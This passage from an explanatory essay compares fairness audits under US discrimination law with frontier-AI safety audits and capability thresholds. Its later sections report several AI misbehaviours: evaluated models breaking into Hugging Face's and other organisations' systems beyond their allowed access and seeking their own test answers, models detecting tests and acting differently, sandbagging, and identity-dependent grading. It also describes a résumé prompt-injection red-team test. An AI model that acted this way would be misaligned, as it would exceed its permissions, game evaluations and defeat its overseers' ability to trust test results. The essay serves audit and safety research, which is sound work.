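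Theft raises a similar problem, because someone who steals a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) can run the model without the safeguards around the public version. At least two frontier companies have had AI research secrets stolen, according to Brundage and colleagues.

There are also practical reasons for the move. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models are released roughly every 110 days. They rate model-level audits as the most expensive and the quickest to go out of date, because models change and people keep finding new ways around their safeguards. Decision-making structures change more slowly and cost less to audit.

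### The people around the software

Accountability researchers have also widened what they audit, but towards the people around a system. They insist on studying the sociotechnical system, which means the software together with its users, the institution that runs it and the people it affects. This matters in the hiring example because the same ranking could lead to different shortlists depending on how the recruiters work.

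Birhane and colleagues argue that audits seldom produce accountability, partly because auditors focus on a model's outputs and neglect the organisation around it. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) draws on this argument. Its assessment covers leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end users and affected communities, and runs from the initial case for building a system to monitoring after launch. For the hiring product, an assessor could ask whether the employer needed a ranking at all and what rejected applicants experienced.

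Kim and colleagues tried the method on a private firm's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, and interviewed six experts about it. They report early evidence that the method can find problems specific to a system, but they did not test whether better processes cause better outcomes.

Commercial audits can also start from the particular case. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) describes an auditing method that uses the same definitions of risk and grades of severity in every audit, but begins each one with a specific system, its data and the access available.

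### Common ground, or a check of paperwork?

Both communities now want to look inside organisations, and their methods for auditing companies overlap. Both interview staff and examine how decisions were reached. Mökander and colleagues even use *Gender Shades* to argue for governance audits. They suggest that the companies it examined improved their products so quickly after the study that the main fault must have been poor risk management. A governance auditor could also check whether a developer responds to evidence of discrimination in products that use its model. A rejected applicant's complaint could then reach the company best able to change the model.

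The two communities' methods have converged, but they often have different organisations in mind. Brundage and colleagues mean the developer, while Kim and colleagues also examine institutions that use AI, such as the housing agency. Mökander and colleagues considered governance audits for companies that build on a model, but thought they would be hard to carry out because there are so many such companies. If only developers undergo governance audits, nobody examines the employer's decisions about how to use its hiring product.

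The main objection to company-level auditing is that it can become a check of paperwork. Governance auditors rely mainly on interviews, documents and walk-throughs of procedures. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, a credit-reporting company that had risk registers and incident-handling policies but left known software flaws unpatched, which attackers exploited in a major data breach in 2017. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) makes a similar criticism of ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI. Auditors who certify a company under it check that management processes exist, but not whether staff understand what they are managing. The paper proposes auditing that understanding directly. Bogen (2025), in *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, warns that vague terminology allows "checkbox compliance", which looks rigorous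 but ignores real risks.

Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) reports Bogen's view that outside tests alone will not make frontier models safe. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, which Bogen co-wrote, makes a related point about hiring, concluding that New York City's audit law appears too narrow to have meaningfully changed what employers do.

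Gomez and colleagues would combine the levels, so that technical evidence can confirm or contradict what managers describe, but one team need not do all the work. Buck, in *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, distinguishes generating facts, for example by attacking a company's defences, from analysing evidence that others have produced. He criticises *Frontier AI Auditing* for merging the two, since they probably require different skills. Mökander and colleagues likewise expected different auditors to work at different levels. If the tasks are separate, though, the analyst must be able to order further tests, such as a check that the company's servers are patched as its policy requires.

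## The standard an audit applies: discrimination law or capability thresholds

An auditor of a hiring product that runs on a frontier model can judge the results by two very different standards. The employer's shortlists fall under American employment-discrimination law, which Congress and the courts have been developing since 1964. Capability thresholds apply to the underlying model and determine when it needs extra safeguards. AI companies have written most of these thresholds themselves, and the oldest date from 2023.

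### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars employers from discriminating by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. It prohibits disparate treatment, which means intentionally treating someone worse because of one of these traits. It also prohibits disparate impact, which requires no intent. An employer is liable for disparate impact if it uses a test or rule that looks neutral but disproportionately excludes one group, and cannot show that the job calls for that test or rule.

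The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The company required a high-school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Neither was significantly related to doing the job well, and both disproportionately excluded Black workers. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court held that Congress was concerned with the consequences of employment practices as well as the motives. Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991.

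A disparate-impact case now has three steps, as the Office of Legal Counsel, which gives legal advice to the US executive branch, explains in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). The person suing must first show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the person suing can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less impact. A bias audit usually supplies evidence for the first step only.

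### Working out the impact ratio

Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply for a job, and the employer selects 200 of the men and 150 of the women for interview. The selection rates are 40% and 30%, so the impact ratio is 30/40, or 0.75.

The usual benchmark for this figure comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the EEOC (1978), the federal agency that enforces Title VII, adopted with three other federal bodies. Under the "four-fifths rule", agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact (another name for disparate impact) and a higher ratio as no such evidence. The employer in the example falls slightly short. If six of its 350 interviews had gone to women instead of men, for a total of 194 men and 156 women, the ratio would have been just over 0.8.

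The ratio doesn't depend on how many people applied. Selecting 8 of 20 men and 6 of 20 women gives 0.75, but if both groups had equal prospects, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more often than not. With 500 applicants in each group and the same selection rates, it would do so only about once in a thousand times. An employer can also clear the guideline with a gap that chance would almost never produce. For example, selecting 2,000 of 5,000 men and 1,700 of 5,000 women gives a ratio of 0.85.

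The Guidelines allow for both problems. Agencies may count a smaller difference as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and may discount a larger one that rests on small numbers. *An Analysis of the EEOCC "Four-Fifths" Rule* calculates that the rule alone would miss many real cases of discrimination and wrongly flag a substantial fraction of fair practices. The EEOC's *Assessing Adverse Impact in Software, Algorithms, and Artificial Intelligence* (2023) called the rule "merely a rule of thumb" and suggested that employers ask the vendor of an AI tool whether it had relied on that rule or on a test of statistical significance, which courts often use.

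### What the ratio leaves open

A low impact ratio doesn't prove that the employer broke the law, because the employer may be able to justify it with a validation study, which might show that people who score well on a test go on to do the job well. An employer that chose at random from enough applicants would usually have a high ratio, so a high ratio doesn't show that the product works.

The ratio compares only the finished product's selection rates, so it also can't show an auditor whether the employer had a better option. Under the Guidelines, an employer choosing between two procedures of substantially equal validity should use the one with less adverse impact. This matters more for software than for a written exam, because developers often produce several versions that work about equally well. The EEOC warned in 2023 that an employer might be liable for passing over a less discriminatory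 version it had considered during development.

The result also depends on which selections are counted. Under the Guidelines' "bottom line" policy, agencies will not usually pursue one component of an employer's selection process if the whole process shows no adverse impact. If recruiters correct a biased ranking before they choose anyone, the agencies would probably leave the employer alone, but a bias audit of the ranking software would still report the disparity. Neither calculation includes people whom the employer discouraged from applying.

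Some groups don't appear in the figures. The Guidelines call for records by race, sex and ethnic group, and do not cover employers' duties on age or disability, which come from other statutes. New York City's bias-audit law also leaves out disability. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), Alexandra Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology recalled that when advocates asked why, they were told that disability discrimination would be too hard to measure. That reason has some merit, since many applicants do not disclose a disability, and a video-interview tool that fails a deaf applicant may work well for one who uses a wheelchair. But leaving disability out means an employer can publish a bias audit that shows no problem for a tool that reliably rejects deaf people.

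### Federal enforcement since April 2025

The US government has largely stopped enforcing disparate-impact rules. An executive order of April 2025 directed all agencies to give this enforcement a low priority and to reassess pending cases that relied on disparate impact (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity*, 2025). In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its Title VI regulations, which cover organisations that receive federal money. The Education Department rescinded its own rule in July 2026 (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission then abandoned disparate-impact cases too (Law360, *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*).

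The most important document for hiring is the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion of 9 June 2026, which found the EEOC's guidelines unconstitutional. Its main argument is that employers who fear liability for unequal results will make decisions by race to avoid it. The opinion cites *Ricci v. DeStefano*, in which the city of New Haven threw out the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better than others. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, because the city lacked strong evidence that it would otherwise have been liable. The office would presume that selection procedures are job-related, and hold employers liable only for irrational or arbitrary ones. Statistics could still help prove intentional discrimination.

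Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* summarises a published reply by former leaders of the enforcement agencies. They argue that the Supreme Court has long treated the two kinds of discrimination as compatible, and that the opinion relies on Justice Scalia's solo concurrence in *Ricci*. The opinion does quote that concurrence repeatedly, though it also draws on recent majority decisions about university admissions and voting districts. The concern it raises is partly justified for auditors, because one who finds a ratio of 0.75 and advises the client to adjust scores by race until the ratio reaches 0.8 is recommending disparate treatment. Choosing a less discriminatory tool before anyone applies is easier to defend, and the EEOC recommended it in 2023.

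The EEOC's enforcement plan for 2025 to 2029 prioritizes disparate treatment, according to Arnall Golden Gregory's *What Employers Need to Know About the EEOC’s Rescission*. On 31 July, the federal personnel office removed references to the Uniform Guidelines from its hiring rules (NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*). The EEOC has also asked the White House to review a proposal to rescind the guidelines (Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*). The EEOC's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027, according to the National Law Review.

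Rejected applicants can still sue for disparate impact under Title VII. Only Congress or the Supreme Court can end that liability, as *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (Daily Report, 2026), an article by an employment law firm, points out. States including California and New Jersey have also adopted or proposed their own rules on AI in hiring. A ratio of 0.75 is unlikely to bring a federal investigation now, but a private plaintiff could still use it in court.

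### How developers set a capability threshold

A discrimination case starts with people an employer has already turned away, whereas a developer sets a capability threshold by considering a severe future harm, such as an attack on a power grid. The developer works out what a model would have to be able to do to make that harm much more likely. It then describes that level of ability, chooses tests that should show when a model is near it, and decides which safeguards the model will need.

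Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, used this structure. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the policy paired levels of capability with sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and Anthropic committed to pause if it could not put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Under the May 2025 *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic could deploy a model if its abilities were far enough below the next threshold, or if the model had passed that threshold but Anthropic had applied the stricter ASL-3 safeguards and checked that nothing further was necessary.

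OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability thresholds, "High" and "Critical". If a model reaches "High", OpenAI does not deploy it until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. If a model under development reaches "Critical", OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

### Cyberattacks in three frameworks

OpenAI applied its Critical threshold for the first time in 2026. On 7 August it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber abilities in Astra, a then unreleased model, based on several days of internal tests and expert judgement. By 1 September it had run more tests and concluded that Astra met the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains the threshold as meaning that, with the right tools and access, the model can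 find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step.

The finding led OpenAI to pause Astra, which it released about a month later with stronger safeguards and a warning about the model's hacking abilities (Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*). OpenAI also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). A voluntary standard therefore delayed a major product, but OpenAI itself had written the threshold, run the tests and decided when the safeguards were good enough.

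Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". In the September 2025 version, a model reaches the level for cyberattacks if it helps attackers enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. The company runs tests meant to give early warning, and a model that reaches the level needs a review of its safeguards before release. An auditor could not judge the added harm without also estimating how many attackers would use the model and how well their targets would defend themselves. OpenAI's wording instead describes something the model can do, which a tester can at least try to observe.

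Anthropic's May 2025 policy set no formal threshold for cyberattacks and listed them as a capability to keep investigating. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026 and now includes a safety roadmap, recommendations for the whole industry, and risk reports on the company's own models, with provisions for outside review. A reviewer of such a report has to decide whether Anthropic's argument about risk is sound, which takes more judgement than checking a test result against a limit.

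### Who can change a threshold

All three companies can rewrite their own frameworks. At OpenAI, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group oversees the framework and recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership makes the final decisions. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promised stronger requirements for what counts as sufficiently minimising a risk. The same revision allowed it to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

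The companies have used this freedom. On 14 May 2025, according to its revision log, Anthropic changed its ASL-3 security standard, which sets out whom the company must be able to stop from stealing a model. The standard had exempted Anthropic from stopping only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very capable employees working for a foreign government. A new footnote extended the exemption to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic called the revision minor. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied ASL-3. An auditor could have failed Anthropic's security on 13 May and passed the same security on 15 May.

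Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when it rewrote the policy and dropped its original commitment to pause. It argued that the world could end up less safe if a careful developer stopped while others continued. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was also rewriting its framework. The announcement came shortly after its first warning about Astra, and after another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026)).

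There is a reasonable case for letting companies revise thresholds, since nobody in 2023 knew which abilities would arrive first, and a developer with a fixed framework might test for the wrong ones. However, companies learn that a threshold is badly drawn at about the time it begins to restrict them, so an outsider often can't tell whether a revision fixes a mistake or just avoids the restriction. A public log at least shows what changed and when. An auditor can also ask to use the version that was in force when testing began.

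The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, limits this freedom somewhat. A developer that signs its safety and security chapter agrees to define measurable tiers of risk, to explain why it considers the remaining risk acceptable, and to send its framework to the EU's AI Office. Every signatory must consider four risks: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The risk tiers in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* cover the same four. The developer still decides the level at which a model becomes too dangerous to release, but it now has to defend that choice to a regulator.

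### Law against self-regulation

Disparate-impact law and the first company frameworks roughly fit a division in which accountability auditors apply law and frontier auditors apply company policy, but several newer standards don't.

| Standard | Who sets it | Can a court enforce it? | How precise is it? | What happens on failure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disparate-impact law | Congress and the courts | Yes, including in private lawsuits | Exact ratio, but looser tests of job-relatedness and alternatives | The employer must justify the practice or face liability |
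| New York City's bias audit | The city | Yes, for a missing audit, but not for a poor ratio | Exact formula, no passing score | Nothing under the audit law itself |
| A developer's own threshold | The company | Not by itself | A description in words, with tests the company chooses | The company adds safeguards, delays the model or revises the threshold |
| A framework required by California's SB 53 | The company, because the state requires it | Yes, in a case brought by the state's attorney general | As precise as the company makes it | A civil penalty for not following it |

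New York City's law is binding, and it specifies its calculations more exactly than any of the company frameworks do. Yet an employer can publish an impact ratio of 0.3 and still comply with the audit requirement. A rejected applicant might use that figure in a discrimination case, but any penalty would be imposed under a different law.

Lawmakers have made some of frontier AI developers' voluntary promises enforceable while leaving the companies to write them. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that includes their thresholds for catastrophic risk, a term the statute defines. A company may change its framework but must publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. GovAI traces this law, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act partly to the companies' own frameworks.

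Some statutes also set thresholds. California's law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and the EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 has high-impact capabilities. These thresholds are exact numbers, unlike the companies' descriptions of dangerous abilities, so an auditor with access to training records could check whether a model exceeds them. However, they measure the computing power used in training rather than what the model can do, so exceeding one brings extra duties but does not show that the model is dangerous.

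A standard's legal force also doesn't reliably predict whether anyone will act on it. In 2026 OpenAI held back Astra under its Preparedness Framework, which no court had ordered it to follow, while federal agencies were giving up disparate-impact cases under laws still in force. Still, a rejected applicant can sue an employer, whereas nobody outside OpenAI could have used the framework alone to keep Astra off the market.

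### Meeting a standard that asks for little

Auditors may follow an officially recognised standard and still learn little about whether the system works. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem in probabilistic genotyping software, which American crime laboratories use to analyse DNA samples that may contain material from several people. The software calculates a likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the DNA evidence supports one explanation, such as that the defendant contributed to the sample, over another. A laboratory must test the software before using it in casework, and the researchers treat these tests as audits. ASB 018, a standard published in 2020, sets requirements for the tests.

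The researchers listed everything ASB 018 requires a laboratory to do, reading each requirement as generously as they could. They then compared the list with five public audit reports, all on a product called STRmix. All five could count as compliant. But when the researchers compared the reports with the standard's own aims, they found gaps at every stage.

The most telling gap concerns the software's operators. An analyst must first estimate how many people contributed to a sample, and a wrong estimate can make the result unreliable. ASB 018 is meant to cover this step, but two of the laboratories gave the software the true number of contributors, which no analyst would know in a real case. In a New York City audit that did use analysts' estimates, the analysts guessed too low for 25 of 40 five-person samples, and the software then missed some true contributors. According to the audit report,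 a trained analyst would notice certain odd results and correct them, but the laboratory had not tested this.

The audits were also supposed to limit the kinds of sample for which a laboratory could rely on the software, but none used the observed failures to do so. This matters in court because judges have excluded results from samples outside a laboratory's tested range, and at least one judge has treated compliance with the standard as a reason to admit the evidence.

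Jin and colleagues blame the wording of ASB 018. It leaves key terms undefined, and laboratories can meet its requirements to "address" or "consider" problems with very little testing. The evidence is limited because three of the five reports predate the standard, only one claims to comply with it, and a stricter reader might have failed some of them. Two of the researchers also often testify as expert witnesses in cases involving such software. The study therefore shows what ASB 018 permits, but can't establish how often laboratories take advantage of it.

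Bias audits and capability thresholds can both leave too much discretion to the companies they are meant to constrain. Jin and colleagues cite earlier research which found that New York City's law gives companies wide discretion over whether their software is covered. Among the frontier frameworks, the phrase "sufficiently minimized" leaves a developer about as much room as the word "consider" leaves a crime laboratory. Jin and colleagues recommend that standards state who must do what, the minimum testing required and the steps in between. For a cyber threshold, that could mean specifying, before anyone runs the model, the tests, the result that counts as crossing the threshold and the person who decides.

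## Measuring harm after deployment or predicting risk before release

Even if a standard specifies the tests and the passing result in advance, an auditor still has to draw a conclusion about harm from the evidence. After deployment, the auditor has records of what happened to people and must estimate how much of it the system caused. The auditor may blame the system for a difference in outcomes that has another cause. Before release there are no such records, so the auditor must infer from a limited number of tests what the model could do once millions of people have it, and may assume that it will behave in the world as it did in the tests.

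### A health-care algorithm that predicted costs

American hospitals and insurers use commercial software to identify patients with complex needs, then offer them extra help such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, they apply such tools to about 200 million people a year. In 2019, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues audited a widely used product of this type in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*.

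The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The data included each patient's risk score, the insurance claims the software used to calculate it, and health records with diagnoses and laboratory results. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of risk for the programme and asked doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th.

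Black patients were, on average, sicker than White patients with the same score, so the score did not measure need equally well for both groups. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. At the same score, Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

The software did not use race. It predicted how much each patient's care would cost the following year, on the assumption that expensive patients are the ones who need help, and its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and White patients. But care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, probably because Black patients had more trouble getting care or because doctors treated them differently. An auditor who checked only the accuracy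 of the cost predictions would have passed the software.

Obermeyer and colleagues estimated the effect on the programme by simulating a fairer selection, in which they replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients in the automatically identified group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. No hospital has measured that change in practice, and retraining the software might achieve less. In models the researchers trained themselves, Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted costs and 26.7% when it predicted chronic conditions.

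The researchers contacted the manufacturer only after finishing their analysis. The manufacturer repeated the work on about 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Predicting a combination of health and cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. When the paper came out, the researchers and the manufacturer were still working on a version for general use.

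Obermeyer and colleagues could explain the bias because they had the software's inputs, its target and the patients' later health, data that few outside auditors get. They still could not establish how much being passed over by the software worsened anyone's health, because they did not know how much each patient would have gained from the programme. They assumed, as hospitals do, that the patients with the greatest needs would benefit most.

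### Four million job applications

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses similarly rare data from a hiring product. The vendor, pymetrics, asks applicants to play online games and uses a model trained partly on data from an employer's existing staff to decide whether to recommend them. The product isn't generative AI. The data covers almost 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022.

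Across all positions, the software recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90, which is above the four-fifths (0.8) benchmark. The researchers also calculated the ratio for each position separately, because American guidelines treat discrimination job by job. In 10.6% of positions, the ratio for Black applicants was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant. Those positions received 25.9% of all applications from Black applicants. The pooled ratio did not show this because gaps in some jobs can be offset in others. If the software had recommended Black applicants for those positions at the same rate as the most-selected group, another 11,513 of their applications would have gone forward.

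The 10.6% is a cautious figure because the researchers corrected for gaps that would appear by chance among so many positions. Without the correction, the share is 17.6%.

Before this study, pymetrics had already tried to remove such disparities from each model. Outside researchers funded by pymetrics had inspected seven models and found that the training process did limit these disparities, but seven is a small sample of more than 500 models. A model can also look balanced on its training data and still produce a disparity among applicants who differ from the people in that data.

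The researchers found another harm that no single employer could have seen in its own records. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% were recommended for none, a higher share than independent decisions would produce.

This audit has larger gaps than the hospital study. About 60% of applicants did not state their race. Bommasani and colleagues also don't know what employers did with the recommendations or whether the people turned down would have done the jobs well, so they can't say how many lost a job because of the software. Another company bought pymetrics in August 2022, and the paper didn't appear until June 2026, too late to help someone the software had turned away in 2019.

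### Why a failed test is weak evidence

An auditor who tests a model before release can prevent harm rather than measure it afterward, but has to find out the most the model can do, because some user eventually will. Getting a model to show its full ability is called elicitation. Evaluators do this by rewriting the instructions, supplying tools, allowing more time and attempts, and sometimes training the model further on the task.

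They may also remove the model's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company runs such tests without the filters and monitoring it adds to released models, so it can measure what the underlying model can do. It sometimes uses "helpful-only" versions, which lack the usual safety training.

A model that completes a task by legitimate means can do the task, but failure is harder to interpret. The model may lack the ability, the evaluator may have given it poor instructions or the wrong tools, or the model may have refused or underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Small choices by the evaluator can also have large effects. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether models admit to being AI, it found that the wording of the question explained 26–37% of the variation in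 their answers, while the choice of model explained only 10–18%. Admitting to being an AI isn't a dangerous ability, but an evaluator who tries only one wording could be misled about dangerous abilities too.

### Sixty failures in a row

Even with perfect elicitation, a run of failures leaves room for luck. Suppose a model attempts a dangerous task 60 times, each attempt is independent, and every attempt fails. If the true chance of success on each attempt is *p*, the chance of 60 failures is (1 − *p*)^60. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

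*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049.

A model that succeeds 4.9% of the time would fail all 60 attempts in one test out of twenty. If all 60 attempts fail, the evaluator can rule out success rates above about 5% with 95% confidence, but not lower ones. Dividing three by the number of attempts gives a quick approximation of this limit.

| Attempts, all failed | Highest success rate still possible (95% confidence) | Successes per million attempts at that rate |
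|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | 48,700 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 9,900 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |

The true rate may be zero, and most people who use a model will never attempt the dangerous task. But if ten million people use it and one in 10,000 of them makes one attempt, a 4.9% success rate means about 49 successes. At the same rate, a determined attacker who makes 60 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

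The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, which can make the evidence look stronger than it is. Sixty attempts are often, say, ten tries at each of six problems. If the model fails every try at a problem for the same reason, the evidence is closer to six attempts than to sixty. The calculation also accounts only for chance, so it can't correct for weak elicitation.

### Models that recognise who is asking

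Pre-release testing also assumes that the model treats a test like any other conversation. Researchers from Apollo Research and the MATS training programme used 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets to check whether models could tell the two apart. The models were surprisingly good at it, according to The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*, and Import AI (2025) quotes the researchers' conclusion that this awareness was "substantial, though not yet superhuman". Later that year, Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised tests and, during one, asked the testers to be honest about what was happening.

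In August 2026, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues published a study with Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, on the related problem of whether models change their behaviour according to who the user appears to be. They gave two recent Claude models 280 user identities, each with a name, an email address and an occupation. A quarter were well-known people in AI, and the rest were unknown people at the same organisations, celebrities from other fields, and ordinary Americans. The models did tasks in which the user's identity should not matter, such as grading an answer or estimating their chance of solving a hard problem.

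The average differences were small. Compared with ordinary users, well-known AI figures received:

- confidence estimates 1.4 percentage points lower when Claude predicted whether it would act as it had said it would;
- estimates 1.5 points lower for its chance of solving hard problems;
- grades 0.11 points lower on a ten-point scale.

Claude was also 4 points more likely to reason before predicting its own behaviour. Some individuals produced much larger effects. When the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, Claude's confidence in its own behaviour fell by 5 points and it reasoned 25 points more often. It was also 7.3 points less likely to treat her borderline requests as suspicious. Her name lowered this confidence in 22 of 24 models from several companies, and the drop was statistically significant in 16.

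Reading the models' reasoning would rarely have exposed this. In the main Claude experiments, the reasoning mentioned the user's identity in under 1% of trials and the possibility of a test in 1.5%. Some older models mentioned the user up to 64% of the time. Gemini 3.5 Flash, a recent model, did so in 63% of cases, but the newest Claude and GPT models almost never did.

The study mostly measured what models reported about themselves and how they graded others, so it does not show that models hide dangerous abilities from auditors. Zhong and colleagues also expanded only the tasks that had shown an effect in a pilot, which left out some clearer-cut tasks that had shown none. Still, many alignment evaluations use invented people and companies, so they could miss behaviour that depends on a real person's identity. An auditor could check for this by repeating a sample of tests under different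 names, including those of people the model is likely to recognise.

### Harm before release and tests before launch

A model can cause harm while it is still being tested, so frontier-safety and accountability audits do not divide neatly into work before and after release. In 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face while they were being evaluated. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed the break-in on 21 July and called it an unprecedented cyber incident. *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) adds that the models were looking for the answers to their own test. If they had used those answers, a high score would have been poor evidence of the ability the test was meant to measure.

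Anthropic then searched the records of 141,006 of its test runs and found six in which its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three outside organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with its testing partner, Irregular, had left the test environment connected. OpenAI reported that a faulty set-up at Irregular had also let models in OpenAI's tests reach the internet.

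The earliest Anthropic incidents happened in April, and Anthropic did not notice any of them until July. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), one involved an internal research model that the company did not intend to release, so no launch audit would have covered it.

Anthropic found these incidents by searching past records for harm that had already happened, which is how accountability auditors usually work. Small samples can miss incidents this rare. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so a random check of 60 runs would have had a 99.7% chance of finding nothing wrong. But the runs covered different models and tasks, so this isn't the failure rate of any one model.

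The account also comes from Anthropic itself, although the company was discussing an independent review with METR. Freedman and Hadfield, who campaign for independent verification, argue that the public knows about the incidents only because the companies chose to disclose them. Their argument is more convincing for Anthropic than for OpenAI, because in OpenAI's case Hugging Face's security team had itself noticed suspicious activity.

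Accountability researchers also often test systems before anyone uses them. In Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, Obermeyer said he hoped developers would carry out basic audits "before their product touches a real patient". In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) adapted the correspondence study to fourteen language models, asking each whether to advance fictitious applicants to a phone interview. No employer or real applicant took part, so the results are predictions of what the models might do in a hiring product.

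*Can AI Judge You?* (2026) goes further and examines whether a whole screening set-up is ready for use, using 210 résumés, 14 job descriptions and four models. One test, which a frontier-safety evaluator would recognise as red-teaming, hid requests in a résumé to try to override the employer's screening rules. The risk that such a request would work was about 96%, but fell below 6% when the prompt clearly separated the rules from the résumé.

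### Using each kind of evidence to check the other

A pre-release test is a prediction, and someone has to compare it with later outcomes to find out whether it was accurate. The pymetrics inspection correctly reported how the company trained seven models, but later outcome data showed that an employer would have been wrong to take it as a forecast of fair results across the product. Outcome audits can also suggest new pre-release tests. Since the hospital study, anyone building a similar product can compare its scores with patients' illnesses as well as their costs before selling it.

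Capability tests can put an upper limit on how often a dangerous attempt succeeds, and records of use can show how often people make such attempts. An auditor needs both figures to estimate how many attempts will succeed.

Bogen argues for feedback loops between assessments made before and after deployment. Early assessments can influence a product's design but may miss harms that appear only in use. She also wants the parties to agree in advance how they will respond to a finding, because she has seen developers acknowledge a problem and proceed anyway. Brundage and colleagues would attach conditions to each audit finding and automatically withdraw the finding when those conditions no longer hold, since a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They would periodically review things that change slowly, such as governance, continuously monitor those that change quickly, and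 start a new review after a major release or a serious incident.

The weight each kind of evidence deserves is still in dispute. For *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (September 2026), Krywko interviewed Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, and Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce. Chiodo said that auditors can't rely on test environments alone and must also sample a model's behaviour when it does not detect that it is being observed. Steinhardt doubted the value of having people review random samples of real conversations, because this does not let them anticipate new problems.

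Chiodo's proposal would help with the weakness Steinhardt's team found, since real users differ from test cases. Steinhardt's objection matters most where a single success would be a disaster. Hiring software produces thousands of results a day, so an auditor can learn a lot from records and correct the product before it affects many more people. Auditors can't wait for a comparable record of AI-assisted biological attacks, so they have to rely on tests and on near misses like the six runs in Anthropic's logs.

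## What auditors need to see: outcome data or model internals

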